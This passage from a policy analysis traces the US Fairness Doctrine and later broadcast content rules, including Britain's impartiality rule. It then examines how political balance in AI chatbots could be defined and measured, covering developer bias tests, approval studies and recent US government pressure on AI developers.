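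The FM figures count somewhat against Hazlett and Sosa. The doctrine had applied to FM stations too, but the informational share of FM formats rose by less than three percentage points from 1975 to 1995. If fear of complaints had been the main obstacle to talk on the radio, repeal should have had a larger effect on FM. The share understates the growth, however, because the number of FM stations doubled while the number of AM stations rose by 11%. If the number of formats per station stayed about the same, FM had roughly three times as many informational formats in 1995 as in 1975. Hazlett and Sosa limited their statistical analysis to AM because the way FM formats were reported had changed.

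Satellite distribution is harder to rule out as a cause of talk radio's growth. By the late 1980s a local station could take a national talk show by satellite for much less than it would cost to produce one, and Rush Limbaugh's programme went into national syndication in August 1988, a year after repeal. Repeal covered every station at once, leaving no comparison group, so yearly national totals cannot separate its effect from that of another change at about the same time. Talk radio also grew quickly while the personal attack rule was still in force. This fits poorly with the theory that the doctrine had reduced controversial speech, because talk hosts who insulted people by name were more likely to trigger that rule than almost anyone else on the air.

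Even if repeal caused the whole increase, the study measured the amount of talk, not the range of opinion. Suppose three music stations in one town all switch to the same syndicated host. The informational share rises, but the town gains only one political voice, and its listeners may never hear the reply that the Fairness Doctrine was supposed to secure. Hazlett and Sosa's results are good evidence that the doctrine reduced some talk, but they don't show how much, or whether listeners heard more opposing views before or after 1987.

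### How both parties used the rules

Governments also used broadcast content rules against their critics, even before the Fairness Doctrine existed. Samples and Matzko (2020), in *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest*, recount the case of Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles preacher whose radio attacks forced the district attorney and the city prosecutor to resign. At Shuler's licence renewal hearing, the former prosecutor volunteered as the complainant's lawyer and questioned the witnesses. The hearing examiner recommended renewal, but the Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, overruled him and took away the licence. The 1941 ban on editorials grew out of a case against a network that had criticised President Roosevelt. The network kept its licence by promising to stop.

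In 1963 the Kennedy White House used the Fairness Doctrine against conservative radio hosts who were attacking the nuclear test ban treaty, secretly organising a citizens' committee to demand airtime for replies. The Democratic Party used the same method in the 1964 presidential election against supporters of Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate. Bill Ruder, a former assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, later said the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. A lawyer working for the party observed that small stations carried these programmes for the money and would drop them once they became a nuisance.

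Hazlett and Sosa report that the 1964 campaign produced 1,035 letters and 1,678 hours of free airtime, while Samples and Matzko report some 1,700 free broadcasts. The airtime and broadcast figures probably come from the same count. Broadcasts seem the more likely unit, since many political programmes on these stations were short.

The case in which the Supreme Court upheld the doctrine came out of this campaign. In November 1964 the evangelist Billy James Hargis used part of a 15-minute programme to attack Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Goldwater. The Democratic Party had ordered 50,000 copies of the book in advance to make sure it was published. The party's monitors heard the broadcast, told Cook about it and helped him with his complaints. The Court did not know about the party's role when it ruled in 1969 that the station had to give Cook free time. Most of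 the stations that had carried Hargis dropped him, according to Hazlett and Sosa. This is among the most direct examples of chilled political speech on record.

Republicans under Richard Nixon learned from the Democrats. In one 30-day period in 1969, Nixon told his staff 21 times to act on coverage he considered unfair. His aide Jeb Magruder proposed monitoring the networks and sending official complaints through the FCC, citing the Kennedy administration as a model. Another aide, Charles Colson, visited the heads of the networks and reported that they were "very much afraid of us". When CBS gave the Democrats airtime to answer five of Nixon's speeches on Vietnam, the Republican National Committee demanded airtime to respond. The FCC agreed with the Republicans, but the D.C. Circuit overturned its decision. In 1973 CBS stopped broadcasting analysis immediately after presidential speeches.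 Its chairman denied giving in to pressure, but the network resumed the practice some months later, after a memo about a White House meeting he had attended became public.

Government agencies could file fairness complaints. The CIA filed one over ABC News reports alleging that the agency had plotted to kill a Honolulu businessman. FCC staff rejected the complaint in January 1985. In July, the commissioners declined to review that decision, less than a month before they adopted the report criticising the doctrine.

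Both papers warn against similar rules for the internet, so their writers had reason to choose the worst episodes. Still, much of the quoted material comes from officials describing their own plans. Defenders of the doctrine had a better argument, that officials could bully broadcasters by other means, such as licence renewals and tax audits. Much of Nixon's pressure did come through licences. His allies challenged the licence renewals of Florida television stations owned by the Washington Post, which was investigating Watergate. The FCC answered that the existence of other means was no reason to keep the doctrine.

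### The content rules that survived repeal

Events since 2025 support the defenders' point that repeal did not remove the danger. President Trump made Brendan Carr chairman of the FCC in January 2025, and Carr soon revived complaints about how ABC, CBS and NBC had handled the 2024 election. That September, Carr publicly threatened action over remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC took Kimmel's show off the air for several days.

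In 2026 the equal-time rule for candidates became the main dispute. The rule exempts genuine news programmes, and in 2002 the FCC decided that ABC's talk show *The View*, which often criticises Trump, qualified. Carr has suggested that it does not. ABC asked the FCC to confirm the exemption, and by July the public had sent more than 77,000 comments, according to Noveck's *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* (2026). ABC argued that the government may not "sit in an editor's chair". Carr replied that the FCC would follow the facts and the law, according to Jacobson's *Carr's FCC ABCs* (2026).

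Tani (2026) reported in *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* that by then the show had been booking fewer candidates since February. The equal-time rule had apparently led a programme to invite fewer candidates, as the FCC's 1985 analysis would predict. One talk show is a small sample, and producers have other reasons to change their guests, but the show made the cuts before the FCC had ruled on the exemption.

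In April, shortly after a joke by Kimmel angered Trump, Carr ordered eight stations owned by ABC to apply years early to renew their licences. The renewals were not due to begin until at least 2028, according to *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026). The FCC said it needed the review because ABC had not handed over documents for an investigation of its diversity practices. ABC sued in August, calling the order retaliation for its programmes.

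On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review while the case continues. She found that the threat of losing a licence was enough to "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness", as quoted in Inquisitr's *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses* (2026). Kunzelman and Bedayn's *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* reported that she refused ABC's wider request for an order against any future threats, formal or informal, because the network had not specified what they might be. The FCC said the decision to block the review was wrong and that it expected to win.

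Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, took the ruling as proof that the agency's threats fail when a broadcaster fights them. That may be true for a company with Disney's lawyers, but ABC had been under review for seven months by then, a problem similar to the one KREM had faced.

### Britain's due impartiality rule

Britain still has a balance mandate, which is in some ways stricter than the Fairness Doctrine was. Under the Communications Act 2003, broadcasters must present news with due impartiality. Television and national radio services must also treat political controversies and current public policy impartially, and the licence holder may not use its programmes to express its own opinions on them. The Fairness Doctrine allowed broadcasters to air editorials on such subjects.

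The regulator, Ofcom, defines "due" as appropriate to the subject and the type of programme, so a broadcaster need not give every view equal time. A presenter may argue for a position if the programme, or the series as a whole, adequately represents other views. On the most important controversies, Ofcom's Broadcasting Code requires a wide range of significant views in the programme or in clearly linked and timely ones. This leaves less room for the disputes the FCC had faced over which period to examine.

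Like the FCC, Ofcom relies mainly on complaints made after a broadcast. It decides whether a complaint raises a possible breach, asks the broadcaster to respond and publishes its findings. It can order a channel to broadcast those findings, fine it or, in serious cases, revoke its licence. In 2019 it fined the Russian state-funded channel RT £200,000 for breaches in seven programmes shown over about six weeks, and the courts upheld Ofcom's decisions.

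The hardest recent cases have involved GB News, a channel launched in 2021 that employs outspoken presenters, including serving politicians. In February 2024 it gave the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, an hour to answer questions from a studio audience, and 547 people complained. Ofcom found that neither the audience nor the presenter had challenged him enough, and that the channel had not included other significant views in a linked programme. Ofcom fined GB News £100,000, which the channel called an attack on free speech.

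GB News did better in another case. In February 2025 the High Court quashed Ofcom's rulings against two editions of a programme in which Jacob Rees-Mogg had reported breaking news while he was a Conservative member of parliament. Ofcom's code generally bars politicians from presenting news programmes but lets them present current affairs. The court found that Ofcom had wrongly applied the rules for news programmes to news items within a current affairs programme. The American rule, by contrast, exempts *The View* only if it counts as news.

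The British channel GB News is built around opinionated presenters even though it is subject to a balance mandate, so it is difficult to claim that such a mandate must silence political argument. However, nobody can observe what British broadcasters would have aired without the rule, and Britain has not had a repeal that would allow a comparison like Hazlett and Sosa's. Ofcom is also more independent of party politics than the FCC, whose chairman is chosen by the president, although British ministers appoint Ofcom's chair. A country that copied the British rule without a similarly independent regulator could get results closer to the American record.

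## What a balance rule for AI would have to measure

To enforce a balance mandate for AI, a regulator would have to score a sample of each model's answers against a definition of balance. Researchers and developers have proposed several definitions, and the same answer can satisfy some but not others.

### One answer under five definitions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the state should give parents school vouchers, public money for private school fees. The chatbot argues for vouchers in the first 90 words of its reply, with a story about a boy who left a failing school and the results of a favourable study. In the remaining 90 words, it says that teachers' unions dislike vouchers and that some people worry about school budgets.

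The simplest definition of balance is equal space for each side. A grader marks which words support which side and counts them. The voucher answer passes this test, even though it gives evidence for the supporters and little more than a description of who the opponents are. The FCC's method had the same weakness when it timed the motorcycle helmet report. A developer could pass by writing a long but weak paragraph for the side it disliked.

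Balance could instead mean dividing space in proportion to public support, in which case the grader also needs an opinion poll. If 60% of the public favour vouchers, supporters should get 108 of the 180 words, so the answer fails because it gives opponents too many words. The result depends on whom the pollsters asked, when, and how they worded the question. This definition also gives the least space to new or unpopular ideas, which may be the ones people know least about.

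A rule could also measure how many of the reasonable views an answer covers. Someone lists the reasonable positions, and the score is the share that appear in the answer. If the list for vouchers has three positions (for everyone, for nobody, and only for poor families), the answer covers two of the three. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, discuss a measure of this kind, the OvertonScore, which another team tested with 1,208 participants. They object that the score always improves as a model adds perspectives, even if the answer becomes too long to read. The score also depends on which views the person writing the list considers reasonable.

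Testing whether a model treats mirrored requests equally requires at least two answers. The tester asks the model for one essay in favour of vouchers and one against, and a grader compares their quality. A model that writes two good essays passes, even if it gives a lopsided answer to anyone who simply asks about vouchers.

Finally, a tester can ask people on both sides of the issue whether they approve of the answer. If 75% of voucher supporters approved and 45% of opponents did, the answer would fail by 30 points, even if each side got exactly half the words. But raters cannot notice that an answer omits an argument they have never heard, and people with strong opinions tend to see even careful coverage as biased against them, which researchers call the hostile media effect.

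The same 180 words are balanced if judged by word count, too kind to opponents if judged by the poll, and unfair to opponents if judged by approval. A law that required "balance" without saying which measure to use would leave the choice to the regulator.

### Why political questionnaires are weak instruments

Many studies of slant in AI models use none of these definitions. They give the model a questionnaire, such as the Political Compass Test, and record how far its answers fall from the centre. Stray and colleagues object that nobody has shown the centre of such a test to be neutral. The centre's location depends on which statements the test's writers chose. Comparing the model with average public opinion does not solve this problem, because that average is also a political position.

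Questionnaires also test models on a task that users seldom give them. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticises multiple-choice tests for covering only a narrow part of everyday use and missing the bias that can appear in open-ended answers. A model can also look neutral on a questionnaire and still change people's opinions, as in Fisher's experiment.

A single left-right score also hides differences on issues that don't follow the left-right divide. Stray's team asked thousands of Americans for their views on 20 issues and found that opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main liberal-conservative divide. Questionnaires are cheap and may reveal a large change between two versions of a model, but they are a poor basis for a legal finding of imbalance.

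### Equal approval from opposing sides

The most developed alternative is "maximum equal approval," which Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). Under this standard, a model's default answer to a controversial question should be one that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their view, with that percentage as high as possible. It is a numerical version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors try to write articles that the main parties to a dispute accept as accurate accounts of their views.

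Stray rejected the idea that a neutral AI should never change anyone's mind. A developer could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but the model would then have to hide good evidence or argue against it. So if a regulator sees a shift in users' opinions in the persuasion experiments, that does not by itself show that a model treated them unfairly.

Stray and colleagues later turned the proposal into a formal definition and tested it. In their definition, an answer gets approval s₁ from one side and s₂ from the other. It is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. Without the frontier condition, a refusal that both sides disliked equally would count as perfectly neutral.

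The researchers chose 20 US policy issues on which people disagree largely about values, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it, and lightly edited them. Five models then answered all 200 questions in their default manner: OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Meta's Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote three more answers to each question, one arguing for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs, which brought the total to 1,600 answers.

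The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans through the survey platform Prolific. Each participant gave their position on four of the issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. Participants then rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale on which 0.5 is the midpoint and 0.75 means "agree".

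| Type of answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side | Issues on which it was the most neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both liberals and conservatives. That is encouraging, though 0.60 is closer to indifference than to agreement. The default answers of every model except Grok scored higher with liberals than with conservatives.

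Grok's scores show why the gap alone is a bad measure. Its average gap was as small as that of the balanced answers, but both sides liked its answers less. The average was also small partly because opposite leans cancelled out. Grok did better with liberals on abortion and with conservatives on deportation, but a regulator who averaged across issues would count it as balanced.

Each side rated the balanced answers only about 0.06 lower than answers that argued its own case. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who object to including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin."

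The average loss from balance also depended on the wording of the rating question, falling to 2% or less when participants judged whether an answer was fair rather than whether they approved of it. Stray's original proposal was closer to the fairness question. A law based on approval would have to specify the wording, because the same pass mark could be easy to reach with one question and hard with the other.

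Balance lowered ratings only slightly, which could also support market pluralism. If people like a balanced model almost as much as one that agrees with them, developers may have commercial reasons to offer balance without a mandate. But participants rated one answer at a time and never chose between models, so the study is only indirect evidence of which models they would use.

The study's data are much better for comparing types of answer than for judging individual ones. Its 29,736 readings average about 19 per answer, divided between the two sides, far too few to decide whether a particular answer was neutral.

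### The developers' own tests

Developers mostly use AI models as graders, which is much cheaper than asking thousands of people. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. Another AI model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side where several legitimate views exist, and declining to answer without a valid reason.

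The two older models OpenAI tested, o3 and GPT-4o, had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107 at worst. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Even the reference answers OpenAI prepared to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so a regulator using this test would have to decide how much bias to tolerate.

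OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure understates how common bias is among political answers. If one answer in twenty were political, the share among those answers could be as high as 0.2%. That would still be low, but the test left out behaviour involving web search, where the choice of sources could introduce a slant.

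Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories and jokes. For each pair, an AI grader judges whether the model helped both sides equally well, which Anthropic calls even-handedness. The test also measures how often the model acknowledged opposing views and how often it refused.

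Scores on this test are now close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives Mythos 5.1 an even-handedness score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. In October Anthropic reported 99% for three newer models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site. The site could not find how many prompt pairs Anthropic had used, which model had graded them, or the margin of error.

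A Claude model grades the Claude models, which is a weakness. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs in 2025, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The higher agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right, because two models can consistently make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

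A high score on mirrored requests does not rule out a slant in ordinary answers. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94% on Anthropic's test. Yet in Stray's study, the default answers of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.70 with the liberal side and 0.64 with the conservative side. Both results could be right, because a model can help opposing campaigners equally well and still answer plain questions in ways one side prefers.

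### How many answers a regulator would need

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a model's answers about vouchers lean in favour, and a grader marks each answer as leaning for or against. The usual formula for the sample size is n = p(1 − p) × (1.96/m)², where p is the share of answers that lean one way, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. If the answers split evenly and the margin is 2 percentage points, the regulator needs about 2,400 answers (0.25 × 9,604).

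An even split requires the most answers to measure. If only 5% of the answers leaned against vouchers, about 460 would be enough. But a regulator does not know the split in advance, and testing a model that is nearly balanced on this measure will take almost as many answers as an even split.

Those 2,400 answers cover one issue, so twenty issues would take 48,000. Separate results for five phrasings of each question, as in OpenAI's test, would take 240,000, and a second language would double that. If the developer then released a new version of the model or changed its system prompt, the regulator would have to start again.

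A large developer could afford to generate and machine-grade that many answers. Human ratings are harder to collect, and comparing two groups takes more of them. A regulator would need about 4,800 people on each side to measure the gap between two approval rates near 50% with a margin of error of 2 points. More ratings from a biased grader would measure its opinion more precisely without correcting the bias.

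Anthropic's 1,350 pairs are enough to estimate the overall rate well, but they include only nine per topic. A model could fail all nine pairs on abortion and lose only 0.7 percentage points from its total. The Stochastic Parrot separately tested 36 pairs, and two Claude models passed between 34 and 36 of them. Even passing all 36 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%.

Sampling real conversations would avoid artificial questions, but few conversations are about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in one week were specifically about elections or voting. At that rate, a regulator would have to search about 470,000 private conversations to find 2,400 on those topics.

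On Election Day the share was above 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People were much more likely to ask Claude for help with a decision in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A test based on national party platforms would miss these contests, and there may be no poll to show what the sides are.

### Facts that one side rejects

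False balance means presenting a poorly supported claim as the equal of a well-supported one. Whether to tax carbon is largely a question of values, but whether the climate is changing is a question of fact. Stray and colleagues left purely factual questions out of their study, so it does not show whether equal approval would work for such questions. If one party rejects a finding, its supporters will probably dislike an accurate answer, and a model could narrow the approval gap by being vague.

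Stray and colleagues expect the opposite, that equal approval would push models towards accuracy because each side would object to misleading arguments from the other. They also argue that most real controversies mix facts with values. Both points are reasonable, but they present the first as a hypothesis, and it seems least likely to hold where most people on one side already believe a false claim.

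Stray suggests that a model should give a user who believes in a flat earth the best arguments for it, in the hope that the arguments for a round earth will win. Other users would usually get a plain answer. But he also thinks Armenian and Azerbaijani speakers should get the same answer about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, a question models have answered differently depending on the language. It is hard to write a single legal duty that produces both results.

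The developers handle disputed facts through exceptions to their balance rules. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. At present the companies decide which viewpoints are legitimate and where there is consensus. Under a balance mandate, an official could overrule them, and that official might belong to the party that rejects the fact in question.

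### Issues with more than two sides

Many issues have more than two sides, and someone has to decide which of them count. Stray and colleagues suggest identifying the sides from opinion data with a method called proportionally representative clustering. The tester chooses a number of positions, k, and the method guarantees representation to any group with similar opinions that makes up at least 1/k of the population. If k is four, a view shared by 25% of people is guaranteed representation, but one shared by 10% may get none.

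The tester can then score an answer by its lowest approval from any group, so that pleasing only the largest group doesn't raise a model's score. Stray thinks the practical limit may be as low as three to five groups. He also warns that someone could plant text in a model's training data to make a position look more popular than it is. The choice of population also matters because a view might qualify in one state but not nationally.

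### Requests for one side only

A user who asks for a speech in favour of vouchers does not want the case against them. The speech would fail a test of equal space, and probably a test of equal approval too, judging by the low approval GPT's one-sided answers got from the side they opposed. Taken literally, either rule would stop a chatbot from helping anyone to campaign.

OpenAI's test allows a one-sided explanation if the user requested it. Anthropic's test compares a speech for one side with a speech for the other, which suits persuasive writing better than the alternatives. But Anthropic has trained Claude not to generate rhetoric that could be used for political advertisements or propaganda, while its test counts refusals to write persuasive essays. A developer can weigh avoiding propaganda against helping with persuasive writing case by case, but a regulator would have to say which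 one the law requires.

An exemption for requests also needs a limit. "Why are vouchers wrecking our schools?" is a question, but it invites a one-sided reply. Stray and colleagues found that answers to charged questions like this received lower approval than answers to neutral ones. If the exemption covered such questions, the rule would not apply to many of the hardest cases. A company could also offer a "conservative mode" or a "progressive mode" and treat every answer as requested by the user.

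### Developers who train to the test

OpenAI uses its test to train models as well as to evaluate them, and Anthropic has published its questions and grading instructions. Publication lets outsiders check the results, but it also lets developers train models to do well on the test. A model could become even-handed on the 150 topics in Anthropic's test and remain slanted on others. Mythos 5.1's score rose because it did better on humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user, which does not show that its answers to ordinary questions became fairer.

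A regulator could keep its questions secret and replace them regularly, as exam boards do. Developers would then struggle to check in advance whether they were complying with the law, and scores from different years would be hard to compare. Anthropic already has a mild version of the comparison problem, because it updates its test between releases and this changes the scores of older models. It once left Fable 5 out of a comparison because it had not rerun that model on the updated test.

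Stray proposes to train models on predictions of what each side would approve of. This would be far cheaper than repeated surveys, but the model would learn to satisfy the predictions even where they were wrong. Someone would still have to survey people from time to time to check that the predictions matched what they actually approved of.

### Whether approximate neutrality is good enough

Some researchers accept that perfect neutrality is unattainable but still want developers to aim for it. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible But Here Is How to Approximate It*, a 2025 paper by Fisher, Appel and colleagues, takes this view. Stray points to Wikipedia, whose editors apply a neutrality policy every day without first settling what objectivity is. His team's balanced answers followed a simple format and came within 0.01 of equal approval on average, so any large developer seems able to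 achieve a fair approximation of neutrality.

This is a strong argument for testing models and publishing the results, but a weaker one for legal penalties. A rough measure can catch a model that writes a detailed essay for one party and a few bullet points for the other, just as the FCC needed no precise measure in the KKHI case. But if one side rates an answer 0.70 and the other rates it 0.64, a legal penalty requires someone to decide whether that gap is unlawful, and the gap may change with the rating question or the choice of issues. If a mandate punished only gross failures, it would permit most of the slant that researchers have found.

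Stray and colleagues argue that a society needs a number of models that people on all sides use and trust. They do not claim that every model should be neutral, and they accept that there are good arguments for models designed for advocacy. But Stray does not think a variety of products is enough, because each product will still face controversial questions its designers never anticipated and will need a reasonable default for them.

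## Government pressure for neutral AI and how developers respond

No U.S. federal law requires AI models to be politically balanced, but since July 2025 officials have used government purchasing and consumer-protection law to press developers about their models' political answers. The four measures below mostly target slant that the developer intended or concealed. None requires a model to present contrasting views, so none is a full balance mandate.

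| Measure | Who has to comply | What it demands | Who judges | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Federal agencies and the vendors that sell them AI models | Truthful and ideologically neutral models | The agency buying the model | Loss of the contract |
| Purchasing guidance, December 2025 | The same agencies and vendors | Documents about the model, and bias test results if the agency asks | The agency buying the model | Loss of the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach |
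| Missouri attorney general's letters, July 2025 | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta | Internal documents on how the companies shape answers | The attorney general, then a court | A possible claim for deceptive business practices |
| Federal Trade Commission proposal, July 2026 | Companies that market AI systems | Disclosure of unexpected objectives that steer outputs | The commission, then a court | A possible deception case |

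### Conditions on federal contracts

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for the large language models (the type of AI behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy. Under the "truth-seeking" principle, a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the "ideological neutrality" principle, a model must be a nonpartisan tool, and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its outputs unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

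An agency could therefore object to a secret instruction to favour one party, but perhaps not to the same instruction if the developer published it. The word "intentionally" narrows the rule further. A slant can also come from the training text, so an agency that found one in the answers would still need evidence of its cause.

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, its director, Vought (2025), told agencies to write the two principles into every new contract for a language model. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its tests, user guides, and a way to report outputs that breach the principles.

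The guidance doesn't require every vendor to measure political bias, but an agency may ask for the results of a vendor's own bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts, if it thinks it needs them. It may also ask about system prompts, content filters, training done abroad, and any changes made to satisfy a government other than the federal one, which would include China's and Colorado's.

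Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend these contracts only "to the extent practicable", though they should do so before extending them. National security systems are exempt, as are models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence.

Vought told agencies to write contracts that let them drop a vendor that refuses to correct a breach. A vendor would not lose its contract over one bad answer. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the guidance as in force since that date and due to lapse on 11 December 2027. It is unclear whether any agency has ended a contract on these grounds, and the guidance does not require agencies to publish their assessments.

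The order could influence developers without being enforced. On the day Trump signed it, Democratic senator Edward Markey (2025) wrote to the heads of several AI companies, including Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI. He argued that companies with federal contracts worth millions or billions of dollars would have a strong financial reason to keep their chatbots from upsetting the administration.

A defender of the order could reply that the government is a customer and may choose the product it wants. A vendor could also give agencies a version with a different system prompt and leave the public version unchanged. That is technically easy, but it protects public users only if companies keep the two versions separate.

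### Consumer-protection law

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their public chatbots, which had allegedly put Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that he called the answers "deeply misleading" and threatened a claim for deceptive business practices. He also demanded all documents about suppressing or down-ranking material to produce a curated response, which could cover nearly everything a company has written about training its models.

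A ranking of presidents depends on how someone weighs each president's words, policies and allies, so it is a poor example of a factual error. But Bailey may not have needed to win to put pressure on the companies. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that such demands can turn up embarrassing internal messages, which officials then use to shame a company into changing its policies. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not respond. It is unclear whether Missouri took the matter further.

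Developers also faced pressure not to censor lawful speech. In March 2025 the Republican congressman Jim Jordan had subpoenaed 16 technology companies to learn whether the Biden administration had pushed them to censor such speech in their AI products. Declining to rank presidents might have helped a chatbot's maker avoid Bailey's letter, but it would have looked more like the censorship Jordan was investigating.

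The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection and competition agency, proposed a much broader version of Bailey's theory on 1 July 2026. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) followed Trump's instruction the previous December to explain how federal law applies when states make developers alter truthful outputs. The statement relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

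The argument is that companies' advertising and the basic purpose of the product lead people to expect a model that tries to be accurate and objective. A company therefore deceives users if it deliberately steers its model towards some other objective without telling them. The law firm Reed Smith quotes the FTC as objecting to outputs "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives".

Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by lawyers at Covington, lists the FTC's main examples of steering: altering outputs to advance an ideology, to respond to political or public pressure, or to avoid liability under a state law. Ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology generally would not count. A company could protect itself by disclosing the steering prominently enough to change what users expect. Taken literally, the example about political pressure would cover a developer that changed its model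 to please the FTC without telling users.

The proposal names Colorado's AI law, which could make AI companies liable when their customers' use of a system produces discriminatory results. The FTC says that the law appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to advance the state's ideological objectives, and that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Once the law takes effect in 2027, a developer might face a claim in Colorado for failing to adjust its model and a claim from the FTC for adjusting it without proper notice.

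The commissioners voted 2-0 to publish the proposal, and comments closed on 31 July. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and there has been no sign of a final version since. Even a final version would not be binding by itself. The law firm BCLP describes a policy statement as normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, and the FTC would still have to prove deception case by case. But section 5 is already law, so companies have some reason to act on the proposal now.

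### What commenters said about the FTC's proposal

The FTC received more than 300 comments on its proposal, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. The America First Legal Foundation, a conservative group founded by Trump adviser Stephen Miller, wanted the FTC to adopt the proposal in full. It argued that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models treat liberal values as neutral truths, and that no reasonable customer would expect this from the companies' advertising.

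The best argument for the proposal is that developers would have to be honest about a model's political outlook but could choose it themselves. A company could sell a progressive or conservative model if it clearly said so. This would fit market pluralism better than a balance mandate would, since people can hardly choose among outlooks if developers hide them. The proposal would also address a risk to people who use these systems for financial, legal and medical help. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a national-security think tank, treats the systems' integrity as a consumer-protection issue because of these uses.

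Leah Siskind, a researcher at the same think tank, was more critical of the remedy. She told CyberScoop that the FTC was interpreting section 5 too broadly and ignoring a more serious problem, the foreign propaganda that models learn from their training data.

The libertarian Cato Institute asked how the FTC would detect ideological steering. It asked whether officials would put follow-up questions to every model on every contentious issue, and how they would tell a political agenda from a mistake. It also asked whether a model that consistently favoured one view and gave strong evidence for it would be distorted or accurate. Cato noted that the FTC's precedents involved claims anyone could check, such as those involving hidden fees or a health product with no study behind it. The AI slogans the FTC quotes, such as xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", are much vaguer.

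The digital-rights group EFF (2026) questions the word "accuracy" because, in the strict technical sense, an accurate language model matches the probabilities of the text it learned from, and that text may be wrong. The free-market R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) supports action against a patchwork of state AI laws but opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. It also questions whether the FTC could prove deception when most chatbots already carry disclaimers.

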